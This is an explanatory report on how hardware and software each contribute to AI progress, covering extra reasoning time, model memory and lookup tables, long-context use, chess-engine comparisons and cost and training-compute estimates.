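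The argument also applies only to a problem's hardest cases. Most cases in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer that needs fewer serial steps may be good enough.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete example, which can be pictured as two separate roads, each with 100 stretches between towns. A traveler at one end of a road has to say which of two distant towns is at its other end, and can look up only one town's neighbors at a time. With 99 lookups the traveler can always find the answer, but with 49 no strategy is better than tossing a coin.

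Another test used networks designed with many junctions, where an algorithm has to guess which way to go. If each attempt is too short, the number of attempts needed for a reliable majority vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. In experiments with a small model trained for this kind of task and an open reasoning model from DeepSeek, slightly shortening each attempt could require far more attempts to compensate.

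Long reasoning also has an advantage in some less artificial tests. Aggarwal and Welleck, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting on four mathematics tests when both used the same number of tokens. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 model had to carry out long sequences of simple steps. Voting among short answers improved its performance slightly, but reasoning step by step with the same number of tokens improved it much more.

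In other experiments, parallel attempts did better than extending a single attempt. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) made small reasoning models keep thinking when they were ready to answer, which could lower their accuracy. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than this extended thinking. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) asked two larger models to revise their answers up to 40 times. For the same number of tokens, separate attempts were more likely than revisions to produce at least one correct answer.

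These results conflict less than they seem to, because making a model reconsider a finished answer is very different from giving it a problem that needs more steps. The models tested were also early and fairly small, and newer ones make better use of long attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. Splitting the tokens this way raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Newer models tended to gain less from the split. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. The comparison also favors the short attempts, because a real user with ten answers has to work out which one is right.

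Computers can cooperate instead of working separately. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams that were given the same total amount of computing. On financial analysis, which team members could divide up, the best kind of team did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams had to use part of their computing on messages, which left out some of the information each member had. This gives some support to Solomonoff's claim that two experts in one head are better than two in a room, but only for work that is hard to divide.

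### What ten years of faster chips would add

Suppose chips double in speed every two years while the program stays the same. After ten years they are 2^5 = 32 times as fast. If the program's test score rises by g points for each tenfold increase in computation, the score rises by about 1.5 × g points over the ten years, because log₁₀ 32 is about 1.5.

Chips may not speed up a single stream of text that quickly. If each generation is 25% faster, as Erdil estimates, and a new one arrives every two years, chips would be only about three times as fast after a decade. The table uses the gains per tenfold increase from McFadyen and colleagues' tests.

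| Test | Points gained if chips become 32 times as fast | Points gained if they become 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 18 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 14 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9 | 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| HealthBench | 0.2 | less than 0.1 |

A steady gain can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that scores follow an S-shaped curve. If Y is the share of questions a model gets right, then ln(Y/(1 − Y)) rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computation. A model that gains 12 points per tenfold increase when its score is near 50% would go from 50% to 67% on a chip 32 times as fast. On the same curve, a model that starts at 90% would reach only 95%, although it would make half as many mistakes.

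Gains from extra computation look larger when measured by the length of task a model can handle. On AISI's cyber tasks, 20 times as much computation increased that length sevenfold. If the pattern continued, a chip three times as fast would double the length from 2 hours to about 4, and a chip 32 times as fast would increase it about ninefold, to roughly 19 hours. The same 32-fold speedup could raise a test score by 18 points.

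An owner with no deadline can already get these gains by running today's chip for longer. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average. Faster chips are more useful when a task would take too long on today's chip. AISI cites a test called MirrorCode, in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, work that would take a human engineer weeks. Writing a billion tokens would take seven months at 54 tokens per second but 15 days at 750. The actual times would be shorter, because the model reads some of those tokens instead of writing them, and reading is much faster.

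All of these calculations leave the program unchanged. Better chips would also let developers train better models, and these experiments don't measure that gain.

### Tasks without a clear score

Almost all the gains come from tasks whose answers someone can check. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can test its own work, for example by running code, and least when feedback is weak, late or missing. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but 8.3 when it didn't. Even the lower figure overstates the gain, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submitted answers was right. On many real questions, nobody can tell the model when it has found the right answer and can stop.

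More computing time hardly improved scores on HealthBench, which tests something closer to ordinary professional judgment. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or that the automatic grader may have failed to recognize better answers, so the result doesn't prove that thinking longer is useless in medicine.

The results can differ even within one field. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested AI agents on attacking and defending computer systems. Larger budgets gave the agents more chances to explore and recover from mistakes in the attack test, and success rose, but larger budgets brought no meaningful improvement in the defense test.

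In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) come closest to testing open-ended work. They gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems and up to 40 hours of experiments on a single H100 chip. The models chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much chip time the models and experts each needed to reach a given score.

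Longer thinking appeared to help Claude Opus 5.0 use chip time more efficiently. In the most demanding setting, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. There, it needed about 28% less chip time than at its ordinary maximum effort, but the result was uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the model had to judge its own progress. This roughly doubled the chip time Opus 5.0 needed, enough to cancel out one doubling of chip speed. With so few tasks, that result isn't statistically significant either.

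The researchers checked about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs and found none that introduced a truly new component. The human experts' final submissions contained none either, so 40 hours may be too short, or the tasks may not require new ideas. The study therefore doesn't show whether a faster computer would help a model come up with new ideas.

Even these research problems give useful feedback within hours, while a business strategy or a new drug can take years to show results. No experiment has yet measured how much better a model does on problems with such slow feedback when it has ten times as much computing time.

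## Experiments that give a model more memory

More memory can give a model more weights, a longer context window, or a larger external store to search, such as a database or a folder of documents. Extra memory is often harder to test than extra computing time, because researchers who want to test more weights have to train a larger model and compare it with the smaller one.

### How much a model can memorize

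A model can often produce a fact it hasn't stored, as when it works out a sum because it has learned to add. To measure memory alone, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). Each token was one of 2,048 possible ones, which takes 11 bits to record, so a sequence of 64 tokens took 704 bits. The better a trained model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits a compression program needs to record it using the model's predictions. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorized.

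When the training set was small, the models memorized all of it. As the set grew, each model's memorization leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Doubled memory is therefore better used for more weights than for more precise ones.

The models in this test had at most 20 million weights. If the rate holds for much larger ones, Llama 3 8B can memorize 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text takes up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much, so it has to rely mostly on general patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, they found that once the text exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about each passage and became better at predicting new ones. At the same rate, the 100 gigabytes that Byrnes allowed for everything a person learns would fit into about 220 billion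 weights, or about 8% of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

The number of bits a model can memorize per weight depends on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in a test with random labels. In both studies, however, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights.

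### More weights without more computation

A larger model normally does more arithmetic for each token, so a better score could come from the extra arithmetic rather than the extra storage. Mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3 avoid this problem, because developers can add experts without increasing the number used per token. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, found that adding experts in this way kept improving memorization, while reasoning leveled off. They also proved that for some graph problems, no number of experts of a certain width is enough, although a slightly wider ordinary model solves them easily.

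In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) similarly found that memorization improved with the total number of weights, but reasoning needed the right balance between weights and training data. Among models that predicted their training text equally well, those that did more computation per token reasoned better.

In 2024 researchers at Meta tried memory layers, which are large tables of learned entries. The model reads only a few entries for each token. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) reports that models with these layers outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice as much computation.

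### DeepSeek's lookup table

Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, is a simpler kind of table. It works like this:

1. The program takes the last two or three tokens of the text, such as the end of "Princess of Wales".
2. A fixed formula converts them into row numbers, and the machine fetches those rows from the table. Each row contains numbers learned in training.
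3. The model compares the rows with what it has worked out about the text so far. It gives them a large weight if they fit and a small one if they don't.

Fetching a few rows takes the same amount of arithmetic however many rows the table has.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained three models on the same 262 billion tokens, each with 3.8 billion weights active per token. The first was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. For the second, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable experts and used the freed weights for a lookup table. The third had a lookup table more than three times as large as the second's.

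| Test | No table, 26.7 billion weights in all | 5.7-billion-weight table, 26.7 billion in all | 18.5-billion-weight table, 39.5 billion in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
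| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The smaller table improved reasoning at least as much as knowledge. But both models have the same number of weights, so this gain came from a better design. Only the last column adds memory, and its gains over the middle column are mostly smaller. Scores on MATH and HumanEval fell. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger table needed more training.

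The researchers think the table improves reasoning because looking up phrases leaves more of the model's layers free for other work. An ordinary model needs about six layers to recognize that the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" refer to one person, while a model with a table can look the phrase up. The fifth layer of the model with the smaller table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without one. But a table can't replace the rest of the model. With the total number of weights fixed, results were best when the table got 20% to 25% of the weights that are inactive for any one token, and larger shares made predictions worse.

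When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in a trained model, it kept 29% to 44% of its former scores on factual tests and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model released in September 2026 with a 196-billion-weight Engram table. When they replaced every number in the table with zero, the model's PopQA score dropped from 52.4 to 15.6. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts were wrong. Its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell much less, from 82.8 to 68.4.

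These experiments show that a model stores many of its facts in the table, but not how many facts the table adds. A model trained without a table would have stored many of the same facts in its weights. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the smaller table added only 0.2 points on PopQA.

### Moving the table to cheaper memory

The text determines which rows of the table a model will need, so the machine can start fetching them early. It can't do this with experts, because the choice of expert depends on calculations the model hasn't finished yet. Cheng and colleagues tested early fetching by attaching a 100-billion-weight table to two small models and keeping the whole table in the ordinary memory beside the main processor. The models produced 1.9% and 2.8% fewer tokens per second than without the table. The test measured total output for 512 texts at once, so the delay for a single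 text might be different.

This helps a single computer, because ordinary memory is much easier to add than the fast memory beside an accelerator. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) puts the table in memory that several machines share. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes similar tables for Alibaba's Qwen models.

Keeping the table of facts in fast memory leaves less room for the text the model is working on. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's table takes up 203 gigabytes, and Chen and colleagues found that holding it in the fast memory of an eight-chip server left room for a KV cache only a ninth as large. Compressing the table helps, but simple compression to about one bit per number lowered scores by 6.2 points on questions about the least-known quarter of PopQA's subjects, and by 1.5 points on the best-known quarter. Chen and colleagues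 cut the table's use of fast memory to about an eighth by reading extra detail only for the rows that mattered most, and scores fell by between 0.2 and 1 point overall.

### Diminishing returns from larger tables

Kocur added a similar kind of table, called Chorus, to models with 16 million to 349 million weights, trained on Polish text printed before 1918. Kocur then worked out how large a model without the table would have to be to predict new text equally well.

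With a table about as large as the model, the smallest model matched an ordinary one 1.34 times its size, and the largest matched one only 1.16 times its size. Each added weight therefore improved the model as much as 0.31 ordinary weights at best and 0.14 at worst. Very large tables were even less efficient. A 47-million-weight model whose table brought the total to 1.07 billion weights predicted text less accurately than an ordinary model with 107 million. The results come from small models and one unusual collection of text, so the exact ratios may not apply to a model like DeepSeek's.

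Stored knowledge can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added lookup memory to two small Qwen models and tested them on biology and chemistry. One model's accuracy rose from 46% to 53% on questions about laboratory procedures but fell from 63% to 56% on a test of understanding chemistry. The chemistry scores varied by several points between runs, so that drop is uncertain. The researchers got more consistent results by letting a separate program decide when the model should use its memory.

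DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as its V4.1-Flash, even counting the latter's table. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that before the final stages of training, V4-Pro answered 55% of the short factual questions in one test correctly and V4.1-Flash 42%. On the HumanEval programming test, V4.1-Flash scored 79 and V4-Pro 77. V4.1-Flash is newer and had better training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the results fit the pattern that knowledge depends on the number of weights more than reasoning does.

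### The memory a long text needs

A language model stores two lists of numbers for each token in each layer. One, the key, helps it judge whether the token is relevant to what it is writing, and the other, the value, holds the information to use. Patel and Singh give the size of the KV cache as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, that makes 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 131,072 tokens ("128K") needs 43 gigabytes, and a million tokens would need 328 gigabytes, more than the fast memory of a Rubin chip.

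In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculate that Llama 3 405B needs about 16 gigabytes of memory for one user with 64,000 tokens of text and 504 gigabytes for 32 such users. An owner can use the same memory for one very long text or for many shorter ones.

Better model design has reduced these requirements far more than better chips have. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token, apart from a small fixed amount for the most recent text, mainly because groups of layers share one cache and each number is stored in 4 bits. A million tokens therefore take up 0.9 gigabytes, about 1/370 of what Llama 3 70B would need. By comparison, GPU memory capacity has grown about eightfold per decade.

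Ten gigabytes would hold 11 million tokens at that rate, but the model's context window ends at one million, so memory capacity doesn't limit it. Computation is one obstacle, because an ordinary model compares every token with all the earlier ones, and doubling the length of a prompt quadruples that part of the work. DeepSeek's model avoids most of this work by selecting at most 512 cache entries for a layer to read at each step, along with the latest 128 tokens. Training is another obstacle, because a model has to learn to handle long texts. DeepSeek trained on sequences of 64,000 tokens at first and extended them to a million only for the last quarter of the training data.

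### How well models use long contexts

Leading models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 accept up to a million tokens, according to *Beyond Context Length* (2026), but they can't necessarily use all that text well. In RULER, a standard test of this ability, models have to find facts hidden in long texts and do harder tasks, such as tracing a value through a chain of variables. In 2024 most models could effectively use no more than half their claimed length. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that leading models have since largely mastered RULER, but not OOLONG-synth, a newer test with questions about a document as a whole.

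Language models find a single fact in a long text much more easily than they combine many. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B with 30 trials at each length. The model always found a fact at a fixed position, even in 28,000 tokens, and still picked out the most common words 90% of the time. Its accuracy at following a variable through six steps fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. A model that gets each step right 82% of the time would complete all six about 30% of the time, so a modest error rate per step is enough to make most long chains fail.

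*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Although the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew, at lengths well within their claimed limits. Accuracy fell similarly when the evidence came immediately before the question. One remedy was to have the model recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one.

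*General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, and found that its accuracy fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on texts of about 20,000. The longer texts came with different questions, which may have been harder. But in another test, which recorded where the evidence was, Jev and two large language models all did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text.

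More capable models handle long texts better, but their accuracy still drops when the task is hard enough. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and others texts of 128,000 tokens. Several did quite well on the easiest versions of the tasks, but scores collapsed as the tasks got harder. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), models had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of logical rules. Most models' accuracy fell sharply when the answer took more than 10 steps, while GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16. Problems with more steps also had longer texts, but these were still well within the models' context windows.

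All these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, which may do better. A model can also improve without a larger window. In a RULER task that asks for several facts at once from 32,000 tokens of text, Cheng and colleagues' model without a table found 84% of the facts, while the Engram model found 97%. But both scored below 6% when they had to list the most common words in a text.

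### Stores outside the model

An outside store can be far larger than a context window because it can be kept on a disk. People can also update it without retraining the model, so it avoids the main difficulty of adding weights. For each question, a search program finds a few relevant passages and puts them into the context window.

Some storage makes a model's answers faster and cheaper without giving the model more text to work with. DeepSeek, for example, keeps the KV caches of earlier conversations on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so when a user returns, the model doesn't have to process most of the old text again.

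Outside programs can also prepare information before the model reads it. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested models on 174 tasks that required combining information from many records and then reasoning about the result. Models that read all the records themselves got fewer than half of the tasks right. They did better when given the combined result, partly because they had less text to read. This suggests that a well-organized store of information could help more than a longer context window.

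A search can miss relevant items, though, and the risk grows with the number of items a question depends on. Suppose a search finds each relevant item 95% of the time, and its misses are independent. It will then miss something 5% of the time when a question depends on one item, and about 40% of the time when a question depends on ten. The model also has to search for the right things. If it is working on a problem in medicine and never searches for a relevant result in chemistry, it won't find that result. With both in its context window, the model would at least have a chance to connect them.

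### Holding a whole field in mind

That chance is the basis of Bostrom's suggestion, in the excerpt from AI Impacts, that a larger working memory might let machines "intuitively grasp complex relationships". A scientific field with 10,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each would contain 100 million tokens. At 890 bytes per token, the whole field would take up 89 gigabytes, less than a third of a Rubin chip's fast memory. The hardware to store it already exists, although today's million-token windows hold only 100 such papers.

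The tests give little reason to expect a model to understand the field just because it has all the papers in memory. Models that can find any single fact still fail when they have to combine several, and they get worse as the text grows. The way DeepSeek's model saves computation also makes its context window work more like a search of the text than a reading of all of it at once.

Bostrom may still be right, since models have improved quickly at using long texts. The models that mastered RULER differed from those that struggled with it in 2024 mostly in their design and training. A chip with ten times the memory could store ten times as many papers, but a layer of DeepSeek's model would still read at most 512 selected entries at a time until someone redesigned it.

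## How much of AI progress came from hardware and how much from software

Researchers can separate the effects of hardware and software in two ways. They can run experiments, testing different programs on the same machine or the same program on different machines. They can also fit a statistical model to results from many systems to estimate how much performance rises with computing power, and how much it rises each year when computing power is held constant. Experiments usually give clearer answers, but only a few kinds of program, such as chess engines, run on machines built decades apart.

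### Modern chess engines on old computers

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post, the user hippke tested how much hardware a better program, Stockfish 8 from 2016, would have needed to match Kasparov. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could search, had it play 10,000 games against older engines and slower copies of itself, and worked out which old computers could have searched that many positions in time. Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 on a 486 PC from 1994.

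That date was too early. The conversion used the number of instructions each machine executes per second, but an old Pentium searches only about 20 positions per million instructions, compared with 47 on a recent AMD chip. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke counted positions per second directly and moved the date to 1997. The PC engines of the time didn't play that well until about 2006, so better software could have saved roughly nine years.

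The same tests show how much Stockfish 8 depends on its computer. The number of positions searched falls by a factor of 16 with each row of the table.

| Positions searched per move | Rating before | Rating after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 | 3205 | 97 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 | 2802 | 403 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 | 1903 | 899 |

A 16-fold speedup gives a chess engine nine times as many rating points on the slowest machines as on the fastest, so hardware's share of progress depends on the period. It also depends on the type of program. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000, and did even worse on slower machines.

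The tests gave Stockfish far more memory than most PCs had in the 1990s, though memory affects its rating very little. A more serious problem is that Stockfish's development depended partly on modern hardware. Its developers test their changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken much longer on the computers of 1997, so Stockfish 8 would have been hard to develop then even though a PC of that time could have run it.

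In a forum thread called *The future of computer chess*, one participant says that a 2020 version of Stockfish easily beat Fruit 2.1, an engine from 2005, on the same hardware, even though Stockfish had only a thousandth of the time. The participant also mocks the idea that software progress counts only if the program fits into the 64 kilobytes of a 1980s chess computer, arguing that by this standard 1980s programmers had an unfair advantage over Alan Turing in 1948 and software has never progressed.

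### An old chess engine on newer computers

The opposite experiment, running old software on new hardware, is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke first matched the old engine Rebel 6 against a modern Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was much weaker but not by how much.

Comparing two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, worked better. Over those eight years, good PC processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. With eight times as much computing time, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. It needed 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and longer ones might give different results.

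On equal hardware, the two versions are 379 rating points apart in a list that compares many engines, and 631 apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences. Extra computing time therefore closed 30% to 50% of the gap, and hippke concluded that hardware explains the same share of progress in computer chess.

This overstates hardware's share, because it compares the gain from hardware with the gain from software alone. An owner who replaced both the 2013 program and the 2013 PC got both gains. If a faster PC helps the new version as much as the old one, the gains total 568 points on the first list, and hardware contributed a third of that. By the Stockfish team's figures, hardware contributed 23%.

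Counting in doublings avoids having to choose a rating list. The processors became eight times as fast, which is three doublings. The better program helped as much as a 32-fold speedup, or five doublings. Hardware therefore contributed three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

### What one personal computer can run

Language models are too new to test on computers from the 1990s, but researchers can track what an ordinary machine can run each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that consumer hardware can run models as good as the best ones within a year. According to a copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki, a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

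Most of the improvement came from models that do more with the same memory. Better cards contributed little. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, up from 24 in the previous top gaming card, the RTX 4090.

*Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o*, a post on an investor's blog, reports that by 2026 Google's small Gemma 4 E4B could run entirely on a phone and match GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. By its calculation, the number of weights needed to reach GPT-4o's score on the HumanEval programming test fell 450-fold in 23 months, or about 24-fold a year.

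That figure is shaky because OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o, so the starting point is a guess, and because HumanEval consists of short programming problems. The phone model can't store as many facts as a large model. If its name refers to 4 billion weights, it can memorize roughly 1.8 gigabytes at the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured. Better algorithms have given models far more skill per weight, but there is less evidence that they have also let models store more facts per weight.

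### Accuracy per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the best local models and machines from three successive years. It defines intelligence per watt as the share of questions a model answers successfully, divided by the average power its accelerator draws while answering. The questions included real chat requests, reasoning problems and exam questions. A chat answer counted as successful if an AI judge rated it at least as good as the answer from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B.

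The power figures below are not in the study but follow from dividing each success rate by the reported intelligence per watt.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Accelerator | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Successful answers | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Average power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware, based on the rise in the success rate and the fall in power, respectively, as the table shows.

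This split slightly overstates the models' contribution. GPT-OSS-120B fits into the Apple machine's 128 gigabytes of memory but wouldn't fit into the 2023 card's 24 gigabytes, so some of the gain in accuracy depended on newer hardware. The first year's gain didn't depend on it, because Llama 3.1 8B has about a sixth as many weights as Mixtral and answered twice as many questions successfully.

The result also depends on the measure. Accuracy per joule, which takes into account how long each answer takes, rose 18-fold. By the study's calculation, models again contributed a factor of 3.1, but hardware contributed 5.9, because newer accelerators finish sooner. Counted in doublings, software accounts for about two thirds of the gain per watt, which matters for how hot a laptop gets, and about two fifths of the gain per joule, which matters more for battery life.

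Neither measure focuses on the hardest problems. All the questions were single requests without follow-up, and progress on the most difficult reasoning problems was much slower. Moving the same model from the Apple machine to NVIDIA's B200 improved intelligence per watt 1.4-fold, but using less power doesn't improve a model's answers.

### Statistical estimates from chess to weather

Statistical studies can cover fields where nobody has kept the old programs. Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). Growth in computing power explained 49% to 94% of the improvement, depending on the field. In every field, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power.

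These shares are higher than the 23% to 38% from the Stockfish comparison. One likely reason is that computing power and software both improve year after year, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. If meteorologists buy a bigger computer and write a more detailed weather model for it, a statistical analysis can attribute the whole gain to the computer. "Computing power" in such studies also includes buying more processors, so it doesn't measure how much the individual processor contributed.

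### The price of a fixed test score

Gundlach and colleagues, whose *The Price of Progress* first appeared in November 2025, used prices to separate the causes. They calculated what it cost to run each model on a test, by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price per token. They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

where the score is on the S-shaped scale described earlier. β₂ shows how quickly the price of a given score falls. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that price fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering.

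A price can fall because profits shrink, chips get cheaper or algorithms improve. To reduce the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which any cloud company can run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they found about a threefold improvement a year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. If a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, as Epoch AI estimates, hardware accounts for about a quarter of the combined gain from chips and algorithms, measured in doublings.

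The rates behind these averages vary widely. The price of reaching the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest scores fell 1.7-fold a year.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year because models grew and did more reasoning. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA-Diamond fixed, scores improved only about half as fast, so about half of the progress on this test came with higher spending per question. The effect was much weaker in mathematics and software engineering.

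### Training computation

Other estimates concern the computation needed to train a model. In December 2025 a team led by Anson Ho published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts many tests on one scale of capability. In simplified form, the statistical model is

capability = a × log₁₀(training computation) + s × time

One year of software improvements then has the same effect as multiplying the training computation by 10^(s/a). In Epoch AI's *Capabilities index*, this factor is about six, so each year developers need about one-sixth as much training computation as the year before to reach the same capability.

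Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Together with the sixfold yearly gain in software, that is equivalent to 30-fold growth a year. The next table divides this growth among its causes, using the 36% to 62% yearly growth in 16-bit chip speed found by Rahman and by Del Sozzo and colleagues.

| Cause | Yearly growth | Share, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.4- to 1.6-fold | 9% to 14% |
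| More chips and longer training | 3.1- to 3.7-fold | 33% to 38% |
| Better software, including data | 6-fold | 53% |

By this rough calculation, hardware in the broad sense contributed nearly half of the progress, but better individual chips contributed only about a tenth. The calculation leaves out computation used after training, so it understates the benefit of faster chips for models that reason at length.

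The sixfold figure is uncertain, and some people think it is far too low. *Catch-up* progress, the fall in the resources needed to match an existing model's performance, can be much faster than progress at the frontier. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a 60-fold yearly gain of this kind. A critic in the discussion objects that reasoning models have made training computation a poor measure of the resources needed, because a developer can now use less computation in training and more each time the model runs.

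Recent statements from Anthropic suggest that software's share has grown. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less". A reply points out that the strongest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

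Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so computing power can matter a great deal even if the final training run stays the same size. Kaplan's cofounder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of this research, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

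OpenAI's models have also improved unusually quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes how well 13 of the company's models, before the training that turns them into assistants, predict a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. Their average error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Chips didn't start improving seven times as fast in 2026, so the speedup must have come mostly from larger training runs, better algorithms or better data.

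### Better data

"Algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for much of what these studies measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the term covers any reduction in the training computation needed for a given capability, including reductions from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that new algorithms had a small effect in recent years compared with better data.

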